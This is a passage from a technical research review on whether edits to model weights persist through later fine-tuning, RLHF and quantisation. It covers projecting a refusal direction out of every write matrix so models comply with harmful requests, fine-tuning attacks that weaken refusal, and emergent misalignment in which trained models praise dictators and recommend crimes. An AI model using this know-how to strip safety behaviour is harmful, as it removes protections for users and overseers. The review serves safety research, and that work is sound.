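# Whether safety edits to model weights survive later fine-tuning

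## What removing a direction from the weights does, and what it leaves open

Weight editing changes a neural network's behaviour by altering its weights directly, without training it on more examples. Developers use it to suppress unwanted behaviours and delete unwanted knowledge. The edited model is seldom the final version, though. Its developer may train it again, merge it with another model or compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and once the weights are public, anyone can do the same. These later changes can undo either the edit to the weights or its intended effect on behaviour without undoing the other, and a matrix with four entries is enough to show how.

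### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that could come next. It computes these probabilities using its weights, which are billions of numbers stored in large matrices. The weights stay fixed while the model runs, and a saved set of them is called a checkpoint. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes from a particular prompt, so they differ from prompt to prompt. Changing activations requires intervening every time the model runs, whereas a change to the weights can be made once and saved to a file.

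Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps one long list of numbers called the residual stream, which is hundreds of entries long in small models and can run to tens of thousands in large ones. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector from a lookup table. Then come the layers. Each has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on every token separately. Both take their input from the stream, compute something, multiply the result by an output matrix and add the product back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this as reading from the stream and writing to it. On their account the stream is simply the embedding plus everything that the modules have written so far:

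h = h_0 + W_1 z_1 + W_2 z_2 + ... + W_n z_n

Here h_0 is the embedding, each W_k is a module's output matrix, and z_k is what the module computes just before multiplying by W_k. Each z_k depends nonlinearly on the prompt, but the edit only requires the multiplication by W_k to be linear, which it is. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that usually acts on the copy a module reads and leaves the stream itself unchanged. Elhage and colleagues also point out that whatever a module writes stays in the stream for all later layers unless one of them subtracts it.

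Here, a direction is a unit vector d, in the space of the stream, that tracks a concept or behaviour. The number d^T h measures how much of that direction is present in the activation h. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats it as an approximation that holds in some settings. Researchers can often detect a concept or change a model's behaviour with a single vector, which supports the hypothesis, but they have also found features that interact nonlinearly or spread over several subspaces. The survey also warns that a direction that moves a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the only place where the model represents refusal.

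### The projection edit

The edit itself is one line:

W' = W - d d^T W

The edit replaces W with W' = W - d d^T W, where d is a unit vector. Each entry of the row vector d^T W measures how strongly one input coordinate moves the output along d. Multiplying d by this row gives the part of W whose output lies along d, and the edit subtracts that part. The output of W' has no component along d, because d^T W' = d^T W - (d^T d) d^T W = 0.

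If d = (1,0) and W = [[2,1],[0,3]], then d^T W is the top row, (2,1), and removing d from W gives W' = [[0,0],[0,3]]. In a real model, d does not line up with an axis, so the edit slightly changes nearly every entry instead of emptying a row, but the geometry is the same. The edit also loses information, because the original top row cannot be recovered from W' alone.

There is another way to get rid of d, which is to leave the weights alone and subtract the component from the activations while the model runs, replacing h by h - d d^T h everywhere in the stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, prove that the two operations are equivalent. Let x be the stream just before a module writes to it, and Wz what the module adds. Removing d from the sum gives

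(x + Wz) - d d^T (x + Wz) = (x - d d^T x) + (W - d d^T W) z

Suppose that x has no component along d. Then the first bracket is just x, and the right-hand side is x + W'z, which is exactly what the edited matrix would have produced. After the write, the stream still has no component along d, and it holds the same numbers under both methods. The next module therefore receives the same input in both versions and computes the same z, and the same argument applies to each later module up to the output.

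Removing d from the weights keeps it out of the stream only if the edit covers every write, including the embeddings. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) counts both the token embedding and the positional embedding, which encodes a token's position in the text, as writes to the stream before the first layer. Arditi and colleagues edit both embedding matrices, every attention output matrix and every MLP output matrix, along with any constant terms (biases) that a module adds to its output. If the editor misses a single matrix W_k, its whole contribution along d, d d^T W_k z_k, enters the stream, where every later layer can read it.

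The edit stops the model from writing d to the stream, but it doesn't change the matrices that only read from the stream. If something put d back, those matrices would respond to it as they did before.

Editors can also remove only part of a direction. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, write the edit as W' = W - a d d^T W, where a is between 0 and 1 and can vary by layer. Setting a = 1 gives the full projection, and a = 0.5 leaves half of the output along d. Changing the minus sign to a plus amplifies the direction.

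### What further training adds

After any further changes to the edited weights W', we can write the result as W' + U, where U is the total change since the edit. Methods differ in where U comes from and what form it can take.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with good answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable, token by token. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing answers. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model then generates answers, and training raises the probability of those that the reward model scores highly.

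Either method can run as full-parameter training, which can change every weight, or as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update, U = BA. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of nearly 17 million entries needs only about 131,000 trainable numbers, less than one per cent. Even the smallest LoRA can undo the projection edit exactly, because the required update, U = d (d^T W), is a column times a row and so has rank one. If the edit survives LoRA training, it is because the training data did not push the weights toward that update.

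Quantisation involves no training. It stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest value on a coarse grid, so U is in this case the rounding error. If the grid has steps of 0.1 and the edit moved an entry from 0.52 to 0.46, both values round to 0.5, and the change to that entry is lost. Rounding could in principle undo a fair part of an edit that consists of many small changes.

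The projection edit changes W once and does not constrain any of these updates. When training resumes, the gradient of the loss with respect to W' generally has a component along d, as it does along any other direction. The first training step can therefore change the zeros in the top row of the example.

Unlike removing a direction from the weights, a constraint on updates has to act at every training step. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) proves that a model's output on a chosen set of prompts stays exactly the same, however large the training steps are, if every update to every trainable matrix gives zero on each input that matrix receives while the model processes those prompts. The tokens are the same as before, so the first operation gets the same input and returns the same output. The second operation therefore does too, and so on through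 the rest of the computation.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, use a constraint of this family. They multiply every update to certain MLP output matrices by a fixed projection, which they choose so that these matrices give nearly the same output as before on harmful prompts that the model used to refuse. Yet they also argue that constraining weights is insufficient. To a first approximation, the output of a layer can shift for two reasons, a change in its weights and a change in the activations that reach it:

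Δy ≈ f'(W_0 h_0) ⊙ (W_0 Δh + ΔW h_0)

Here f is the layer's nonlinear function and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Setting ΔW to zero removes only the second term in the bracket. This is consistent with the theorem because, on a fixed prompt, the incoming activation h can change only if a weight earlier in the network has changed. That can happen when the constraint covers only some of the matrices, when it holds only approximately, or when the prompt is one that nobody thought to protect. All three are normal in practice, which is why Peng and colleagues add a separate penalty on changes in the activations.

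One can also keep applying the projection during training. In one experiment, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removes a set of directions from the activations at three layers on every forward pass. The projection matrix equals its own transpose, so gradients pass back through the same matrix, which removes their components along those directions at those points. A weight edit has no such effect on gradients, so training afterwards runs as it would from any other starting weights.

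The direction can also move. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that a model's refusal direction drifts during fine-tuning, most sharply early on, with much of the drift visible after a single pass through the data. Suppose that training leaves the concept on a new direction whose cosine with the old d is 0.9. Projecting out the old d leaves the new direction with √(1 - 0.81), or about 44 per cent, of its length, so an edit that still removes d completely would let a good deal of the concept through.

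### Measuring what is left

"Did the edit survive?" is thus at least two questions, and Glass and colleagues define measures that keep them apart. For behaviour they take some score B, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses or the average length of its answers, and measure it in the original model, in the edited model, and in the edited model after fine-tuning. Behavioural preservation is

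P = (B_original - B_finetuned) / (B_original - B_edited)

A P of 1 means that all of the edit's effect remains, and a P of 0 means that the model has returned to its original behaviour. P rises above 1 when fine-tuning strengthens the edit's effect, and falls below 0 when fine-tuning moves the behaviour past its original level, away from the edit. If the edit had little effect, the denominator is small, so small changes in the measurements cause large changes in P.

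For the weights, the recovery ratio compares strengths along d:

ρ = (||d^T W_finetuned|| - ||d^T W_edited||) / (||d^T W_original|| - ||d^T W_edited||)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. A ratio of 0 means that there is no more output along d than just after the edit, and 1 that the original strength is back. But strength is all that it measures. To see whether training has put back the same numbers, one needs the reversal fraction. With E = W_edited - W_original for the edit and U = W_finetuned - W_edited for the later update,

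rev = -⟨U, E⟩ / ||E||²

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products, and ||E||² does the same for E with itself. This is the share of the edit that the update subtracts back out.

In the example, the edit changed the top row of W from (2,1) to (0,0). If training then adds (-0.1, 0.2) to that row, its length becomes √0.05. The original length was √5, so the recovery ratio is 0.1, meaning that training has put back a tenth of the original strength along d. The edit E has top row (-2,-1), and its products with the update are 0.2 and -0.2, which sum to 0. The reversal fraction is therefore 0, meaning that none of the update undoes the edit.

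For a full projection of a single matrix, the two measures are related by rev = ρ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the row that training wrote and the row that the edit removed. Here the two rows are at right angles.

To see how the edit affects behaviour, suppose the small network receives the input (0,1), and a later layer computes a score by taking the dot product of the matrix's output with a readout vector, (1,0). The original matrix maps the input to (1,3), which gives a score of 1. The edited matrix, W', maps it to (0,3), which gives a score of 0, so the edit has removed the behaviour. Now suppose that further training favours a score of 1 and changes only the readout, to (1, 1/3). The score becomes 0 + 3 × 1/3 = 1, so the behaviour has fully returned even though no entry of W' has changed.

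This is an alternative pathway, a route through the network that restores a behaviour without undoing the edit. It exists because the second coordinate was 3 for this input both before and after the edit, though the readout did not use that coordinate before the edit.

| What training did to the edited model | Top row of W | Readout | Score on (0,1) | Behavioural preservation | Recovery ratio | Reversal fraction |
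|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Added (-0.1, 0.2) to the top row | (-0.1, 0.2) | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Added (2, 1) to the top row | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Added (-2, -1) to the top row | (-2, -1) | (1, 0) | -1 | 2 | 1 | -1 |
| Changed only the readout | (0, 0) | (1, 1/3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding (2,1) undoes the edit. Changing the readout leaves the edit in place but gives the same output on this input, so a behavioural test on it cannot distinguish the two changes. Inspecting the edited matrix can, but someone who saw only that matrix could not tell that the model with the new readout had been trained further. The update (-2,-1) shows that the recovery ratio misses a change of sign. This update restores the full strength along d with the sign reversed, which moves the score even further from where it began.

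In this toy model, training would mostly take the detour. If gradient descent can change both W' and the readout at the same learning rate, nine tenths of the initial gain in score comes through the readout, because the coordinate that survived is large (3) and the one the edit emptied is zero. Real networks have far more routes, and Glass and colleagues did not trace which of them training takes. They did measure how much of the edit training reversed in five language models, and found cases where the behaviour largely came back while the edit stayed almost intact.

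The result of testing the detour depends on the input. On (1,0), the original model's score was 2 and the edited model's score is 0. The score stays at 0 with the new readout because the edited matrix maps this input to (0,0). Behavioural preservation is therefore 0 on (1,0) and 1 on (0,1) for the same weights. Running the edit again doesn't help. The matrix already has no output along d, so a second projection changes nothing and the score on (0,1) stays at 1.

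### Why the order matters

Suppose that a developer plans both an edit and some training. If the edit comes first and training then adds U, the final weights are

W - d d^T W + U

If training comes first, the edit acts on W + U, and the result is

W - d d^T W + U - d d^T U

The two orders differ by d d^T U, the part of the update that writes along d. In the example, this is a matrix with (-0.1, 0.2) in its top row and zeros below. The orders agree only if d^T U = 0, meaning the update writes nothing along d, and a one-time edit does not ensure that.

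This calculation uses the same U in both orders, but gradients depend on the weights from which training starts, so an edited model and an unedited one receive different updates from the same data. In the example, the original network already scores 1 on (0,1), so training it on data that reward a score of 1 changes nothing. U is then zero, and editing the network afterwards lowers its score to 0. If the edit comes first, the score is 0 when training starts, and training on the same data raises it back to 1, perhaps through the readout. Researchers have also compared different orders on full-sized models, with unlearning and compression among the steps.

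A developer who edits the weights after fine-tuning has to estimate the direction d again on the trained model, because it may have drifted during training. After any later step, including quantisation, it is uncertain again whether the edit has survived.

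## An edit that stayed in the weights while the behaviour came back

Glass and colleagues edited five open-weight chat models, trained them further in two ways, and measured how their behaviour and weights changed. As far as they knew, nobody had tested this before. Three of the models are from Meta's Llama 3 family and have 3 to 8 billion parameters; the others are Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B. One of the edits made the models stop refusing harmful requests. After supervised fine-tuning, the models again refused most of these requests, although the training had reversed less than one per cent of the edit.

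### Two edits, two kinds of training

The refusal edit was a full projection in the Llama models and a partial one in Qwen and SOLAR, with a strength that varied by layer. The second edit amplified a direction for short answers. Its strength varied by layer in all five models because uniform amplification had produced broken text in early trials.

To measure refusal, the researchers gave each model 100 harmful requests and had another language model label the responses. To measure brevity, they asked 300 open-ended questions, each with an instruction to answer very briefly, and averaged the length of the answers in tokens.

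The SFT runs used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions with model-written answers. The RLHF runs used prompts from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset and lasted about 420 training steps. Both kinds of run updated all of the model's parameters, which Glass and colleagues regarded as the worst case for the edit.

| Refusal rate | Original | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Preservation after SFT | Edited, then RLHF | Preservation after RLHF |
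|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | -0.04 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

RLHF left the refusal edit's effect almost whole. SFT wiped out 69 per cent of it on average, and in SOLAR all of it.

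| Answer length (tokens) | Original | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Preservation after SFT | Edited, then RLHF | Preservation after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 | 54.6 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 | 77.4 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 | 75.1 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 | 15.3 | 1.13 |
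| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | -0.03 | 74.5 | 0.96 |
| Mean | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 0.73 | 59.4 | 1.03 |

More of the brevity effect survived SFT, but none of the five models scored close to the mean of 0.73. The Llamas kept all of the effect or became even briefer, while Qwen and SOLAR lost most or all of it. Qwen's low score is partly an artefact of its short answers. The original model already answered in 31 tokens, so the edit removed only 14, and training added back about 10. SOLAR's loss is harder to discount because its answers grew from 72 tokens to 128, slightly longer than before the edit.

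Qwen and SOLAR also kept the least of the refusal edit, and they were the two models that received the partial version of it. The partial version doesn't explain why they also came out worst on the brevity edit, since all five models received the same kind of brevity edit. This suggests that something about the models themselves made a difference.

Random variation between training runs could also have affected the results. The researchers repeated one condition, Qwen with refusal removed followed by RLHF, five times and got refusal rates between 0.13 and 0.16. They did not repeat any of the SFT runs, where the large changes occurred.

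### Comparing with models that had the same training

The preservation scores compare a model that has had extra training with an original that has not. If the training alone makes models refuse more or answer more briefly, the scores mix that change with any change in the edit's effect. Glass and colleagues also trained unedited copies of the models for two of the four combinations, refusal after SFT and brevity after RLHF. With those controls, one can divide the gap between the edited and unedited models after the same training by the gap before training.

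| Preservation | Refusal after SFT, as published | Refusal after SFT, against control | Brevity after RLHF, as published | Brevity after RLHF, against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.51 | 1.09 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.54 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.15 | 0.14 | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | -0.04 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
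| Mean | 0.31 | 0.38 | 1.03 | 0.86 |

For refusal, the correction matters mainly in SOLAR. SFT raised the unedited SOLAR's refusal rate from 0.60 to 0.79, so the edited SOLAR, at 0.62, still refused 17 points less often, which means some of the edit's effect remained. In the other four models, SFT hardly changed the unedited refusal rate, and the overall finding that most of the effect disappeared still holds.

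For brevity, by contrast, the correction lowers the apparent preservation. RLHF also shortened the unedited models' answers, from 107.8 tokens to 95.9 on average, so it caused part of what looked like perfect preservation. The edit still accounts for most of the difference. There are no controls for brevity after SFT, so it is unclear how much of the Llamas' 1.18 and 1.22 comes from the edit and how much from training on OpenOrca.

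### What happened to the weights

The recovery ratio averaged 0.004 over all 20 runs (five models, two edits, two kinds of training) and never reached 0.02. The reversal fraction averaged 0.09 per cent. It was highest, at 0.79 per cent, when SOLAR had refusal removed and was then trained with SFT, which was also the run where the behaviour recovered most.

Relative to the original weights, the training update was on average 2.9 times as large along the edited direction d as along a random direction. But it added something new there. In the six Llama runs with a full projection, Glass and colleagues compared the row that training added along d with the row that the edit had removed, and the cosine between them averaged 0.071. The two were nearly at right angles, like the row (-0.1, 0.2) in the two-by-two example.

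The correlation between behavioural recovery and the recovery ratio was 0.23 (p = 0.32). I would not rely on that figure, because a moderate correlation could easily go undetected in 20 runs that mix two edits and two training methods. The sizes of the changes are much better evidence. In the refusal runs with SFT, training reversed 0.27 per cent of the edit on average, while 69 per cent of the behavioural effect went away. It is hard to see how reversing so little of the edit could account for so much of the change in behaviour.

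### Where the refusals could have come from

Glass and colleagues conclude that the behaviour returned through other pathways, but acknowledge that they did not trace any. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, written for a workshop at the ICLR 2026 conference, was less cautious. Its abstract gives the same bound of 2 per cent on vector recovery and states that this suggests fine-tuning "develops alternate pathways". The later version adds that the model may have reused circuits it already had, and lists the question as open.

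At least three explanations fit the measurements. The model could express refusal along a different direction. Later layers could respond to whatever information about harm remains in the residual stream. Or the edited matrices could write to d again, but in response to different inputs.

The low recovery ratio doesn't exclude that last route, because it compares the lengths of rows, and a short row can produce a large output on inputs that align with it. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated vectors typically have a cosine of about 1/64, or 1.6 per cent. So a new row with 2 per cent of the old row's length, pointing along the activations that harmful prompts cause, would put about as much of d into the stream as the old row did on an unrelated input. The old row was presumably fairly well aligned with harmful prompts too, so the new rows may not have been enough, but weight measurements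 alone can't settle the question.

Removing d again after training would also help. Refusals would drop if they still ran through d and persist if the model had found another way to refuse. Glass and colleagues expect them to persist, but they did not re-apply the edit or report how strongly harmful prompts activated d after training. They also measured only the attention and MLP output matrices, not the input embedding, though the embedding is unlikely to account for the whole recovery because it depends on one token at a time.

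Other experiments make the first two routes plausible. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a reference direction for refusals of harmful requests with directions estimated from other refusals. The average cosine was 0.70 for directions estimated from other harmful requests, but only 0.39 for those estimated from refusals of harmless requests. Projecting out one of these two kinds of direction would leave a good part of the other. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes models with several working refusal directions at once. In three models, adding any one of between four and six separate directions to the activations could push compliance with harmless requests below 80 per cent. Those models were specially trained to have this redundancy, so the results show that a network can have several refusal directions, but not how many an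 ordinary chat model has.

The best evidence about the later layers comes from the opposite case, where fine-tuning weakens refusal. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained safety-tuned models on 100 harmless examples, after which harmful requests succeeded up to 85.7 per cent of the time. They then applied the model's output layer to the activations at intermediate layers to see which words each layer already favoured. Refusal words still gained strength through the middle and late layers, but compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. When they swapped activations between the models before and after this training, the final layer had the largest effect on whether the model refused. Starting the response with a fixed refusal phrase halved successful attacks without changing the weights.

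Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, found a similar separation inside a single layer. They compared Llama-2-7b-chat with a version fine-tuned on medical data. On harmful prompts, layer 13's output along the refusal direction was about a quarter smaller in the fine-tuned model. Almost all of that drop came from changes in the layer's inputs from earlier layers rather than changes in its own weights.

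Neither experiment started from a model whose refusal direction had been projected out, so they don't establish how the behaviour came back in Glass's models. But they show that the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it can change a lot while the weights at any one place change very little.

### Did the training data cause it?

Glass and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the training rewarded. They estimate that about 0.1 per cent of OpenOrca's answers are explicit refusals, each of which pushes the edited model towards refusing. Few examples push as directly against short answers. This fits the averages, since SFT removed 69 per cent of the refusal edit's effect and 27 per cent of the brevity edit's.

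In a set of 262,144 examples, 0.1 per cent is about 260 refusals, and far fewer can be enough to restore refusal. Guo and colleagues did it with a few safety examples. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports doing it with one, in models fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, and the result varied by only one or two percentage points depending on which model had written the safety example. In both cases, however, the original refusal direction was still in the weights, and a model without it might need more examples.

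Contrary data is a good explanation for the behaviour's return, but nobody has isolated its effect. Glass and colleagues did not vary the share of refusals in OpenOrca, which they name as a limitation. The obvious test would be to remove the refusals, train again and see whether the behaviour still returns, then add them back in increasing numbers.

SOLAR's brevity edit fits this explanation poorly, because SFT completely removed its effect even though little in the training data opposed it. The workshop abstract gave a simpler rule, that steering persists when the training data do not contradict the behaviour and degrades when they do. SOLAR doesn't fit that rule unless OpenOrca encouraged long answers in a way that affected this model and none of the Llamas. Both versions attribute the loss to "optimisation pressure", but the workshop abstract traces that pressure to the training content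 alone, while the later paper adds the training algorithm as a factor. The later explanation is safer but also harder to refute, because the researchers did not measure the pressure separately from its results.

A rival explanation is that models tend to slide back towards earlier behaviour whatever they train on. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (Poppi and Lukas, 2026) collects cases where fine-tuning on harmless data partly undid behaviours from earlier in training, including safety training and unlearning. If an edit acts like other behaviours added late in training, some of its effect could fade even without training examples that contradict it. This can't fully explain the result either, since the Llamas kept their brevity under the same SFT.

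The contrast between SFT and RLHF is even weaker evidence about the data, because nearly everything differed between them, including the dataset, the number of steps and the learning rate, which was ten times as high for SFT. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the training method. In principle, RLHF worked against the refusal edit, because the reward model gave harmful answers low scores. But RLHF can only reinforce answers that the model produces, and the edited Llama-3.1-8B refused only one harmful request in 100, so the reward model would rarely have had a refusal to score.

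Studies of forgetting support this reading. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that, on a science question-answering task, methods that train on the model's own current answers reach the same accuracy as other methods while shifting its output probabilities less. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes reinforcement learning's lower forgetting mainly to its use of the model's own answers. In Glass's refusal runs, the RLHF update along d was about a third the size of the SFT update, so the edit's effect may have survived RLHF simply because RLHF changed the model less.

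### When the edit adds a safeguard

The refusal edit removed a safeguard, so the models became safer when it partly failed. This result provides little direct evidence about edits that remove bad behaviour. Refusal was more likely to return because ordinary training data contain refusals and the models had learned to refuse during their original safety training. A developer who removes a tendency to flatter users, for example, would want to know how often flattery occurs in the later data, and can't use the 69 per cent figure instead.

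For edits that strengthen a safeguard there is one small direct test. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, propose rank-one safety injection (ROSI), which adds a term to every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

W' = W + α s w^T

Here s is the refusal direction, with length one, w is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength. ROSI differs slightly from amplification because it can add output along the refusal direction even where the matrix had none, while amplification can only scale existing output. In the two-by-two example, with s = (1,0) and a strength of 0.1, amplification adds a tenth of the top row, (0.2, 0.1), and ROSI adds a tenth of the average row, (0.1, 0.2).

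In an appendix, the researchers combined ROSI with LoRA training, a combination Glass and colleagues did not test. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly 15K, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, and counted how many of 550 harmful requests the model refused. The original model refused 99.8 per cent, and LoRA training alone lowered this to 82.7 per cent. The model refused 98.6 per cent when they applied ROSI before the training, but only 85.5 per cent when they applied it afterwards.

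The preservation score is useless here because ROSI had raised refusals only from 99.8 to 100 per cent, which left almost no initial effect to preserve. The formula gives -6. The result is informative because there was a control. After the same LoRA training, the model with the injection refused 15.9 percentage points more often than the model without it.

The reason the order made such a difference is less clear. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that the injection moves the model to a region of weight space where safety is harder to forget. It may simply give the model a margin, so that training can weaken refusal considerably before any answer flips, but a margin alone would not explain the 13-point gap between the two orders. If training added the same update either way, and the injection used the same direction and strength, the final weights would be almost identical. So either injecting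 first changed what the model learned in training, or the injection after training used a less effective direction or strength.

Chhabra and colleagues offer some support for the second possibility. On their medical version of the same Llama model, an automated jailbreak attack succeeded 31 per cent of the time. Strengthening the refusal direction estimated on the fine-tuned model lowered this to 25 per cent, and using the original model's direction at the same layer lowered it to 4 per cent. A developer who repairs a model after fine-tuning may therefore do better to save the original model's direction and reuse it, though this result comes from one model and a somewhat different edit from ROSI.

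They also found that ROSI raised the share of harmless requests that five fine-tuned models refused, by between 5.7 and 9.5 percentage points. Abu Shairah and colleagues report much smaller increases in most of the models they tested, and none in Llama-2-7B-Chat, but they measured these before any further training. Their fine-tuning test counts only refusals of harmful requests, so a model that had become more likely to refuse everything would also have scored well. They also did not measure the weights after LoRA training, so it is unclear whether the injected term was still causing the refusals or the model had come to refuse by other means.

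## Removing a harmful persona during training and after it

Glass and colleagues edited finished models and then let training change them freely. A developer can also block a direction in the activations during training, so that the model never learns to use it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a July 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf, compares the two approaches on a harmful behaviour. Blocking a few directions during training prevented the behaviour entirely, while three edits to saved weights had little effect. His evidence that prevention worked is much stronger than his evidence that later edits cannot work.

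### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples behaves badly on unrelated questions. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 coding answers that contained security holes. The models went on to praise dictators and recommend crimes. According to Nadaf's summary, 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6 per cent were misaligned on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when the training prompts presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

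A popular explanation is that the model infers from the bad answers what sort of character is writing, and then writes as that character everywhere. Researchers call this character a persona and look for directions in the model's internals that track it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations depend on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of those internals.

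The effect also varies with the model, the training method and the data. Nadaf cites a replication attempt that found it consistently in only two of twelve open-weight models. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and got misaligned answers 3.4 per cent of the time with LoRA, but only 0.3 per cent with full-parameter training. Full-parameter training on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers about 22 per cent of the time.

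### Blocking the persona while the model trains

Nadaf looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before giving the model any harmful training. The model first wrote answers under a neutral instruction. He then ran each answer through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the writer as careful. The answer was the same both times, so the difference in activations came from the description of the writer. From these differences he took up to four directions at each of three layers (18, 24 and 30, out of 48) and saved them before he trained anything.

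These directions do influence behaviour. When Nadaf added the leading direction to the original model's activations, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 45.4 per cent at the highest strength that kept the text coherent. A random vector of the same length had no effect.

He then trained the model with LoRA on reckless financial advice. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence.

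| Where and when Nadaf removed the persona | Misaligned answers | Same model without removal | Random directions removed | Narrow bad advice retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, throughout training | 0.0% | 27.7% | 27.5% | 0%, against 90% without removal |
| Weight gradient, throughout training | 26.6% | 26.7% | not run | 82%, against 80% without removal |
| Activations, while a trained model generated answers | 17.7% | 27.9% | 28.2% | not reported |

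He switched the projection off before testing, so the rate of zero reflects what the weights had learned, not suppression by the projection. The rate was zero in all 83 groups of test questions. After a second pass through the training data, it was 0.02 per cent, compared with 25.3 per cent in a model trained without the projection. Training on reckless advice about extreme sports gave the same result.

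The model also stopped giving reckless financial advice. Nadaf had required this narrow behaviour to stay within five percentage points of its usual level, but it fell by 90, so he counts the intervention as a failure if the aim was to remove one behaviour and keep the other. He suggests that being a reckless adviser is part of the persona. His measurements can't confirm this, because he measured both behaviours with the same alignment score, and anything that raised the score everywhere would have removed both. He also didn't test whether the model could still write a villain's dialogue or whether its general abilities had suffered.

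A method that erases what the model learned along with the side effects suits a developer who trained on bad advice by accident. It is no use to a developer who needs the narrow skill, for example to build a model that finds security holes by writing them.

As Nadaf points out, the random control also has a gap. Four random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space account for less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length on average, and the persona directions account for much more. The control therefore shows that removing four arbitrary directions does not have the same effect, but it does not rule out that removing any four heavily used directions would.

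### Why the same projection failed on the gradient

For the gradient version, Nadaf trained only the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, and removed the part of each gradient that would have made them write along the persona directions. This filter did not change how misaligned the model became.

The likely reason is that the original matrices could already write along the persona directions, and how much they write there changes once training has altered earlier layers. Peng and colleagues added a penalty on activations to their constraint on weights for the same reason. Projecting the activations blocks the persona component whatever produced it. Nadaf's own interpretation is that training installs the persona through weight directions that do not resemble the directions in which the model reads it.

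He built an eight-dimensional subspace of the writing matrices' outputs from three published models with emergent misalignment. When he trained a new model on bad data, 17 per cent of the squared size of its LoRA output factors fell in that subspace, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. Blocking writes to this subspace during training removed nearly two thirds of the model's measured preference for in-character text, such as villain dialogue, over a refusal. But it lowered misaligned answers only from 22.6 to 20.9 per cent, so training can evidently reach the persona in other ways.

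### Three edits to saved weights

After each of the three weight edits, Nadaf measured how much more likely the model was to give a misaligned reply than an aligned one to the same question, as a difference in log-probability in nats (units of the natural logarithm). He did not have the edited models generate answers.

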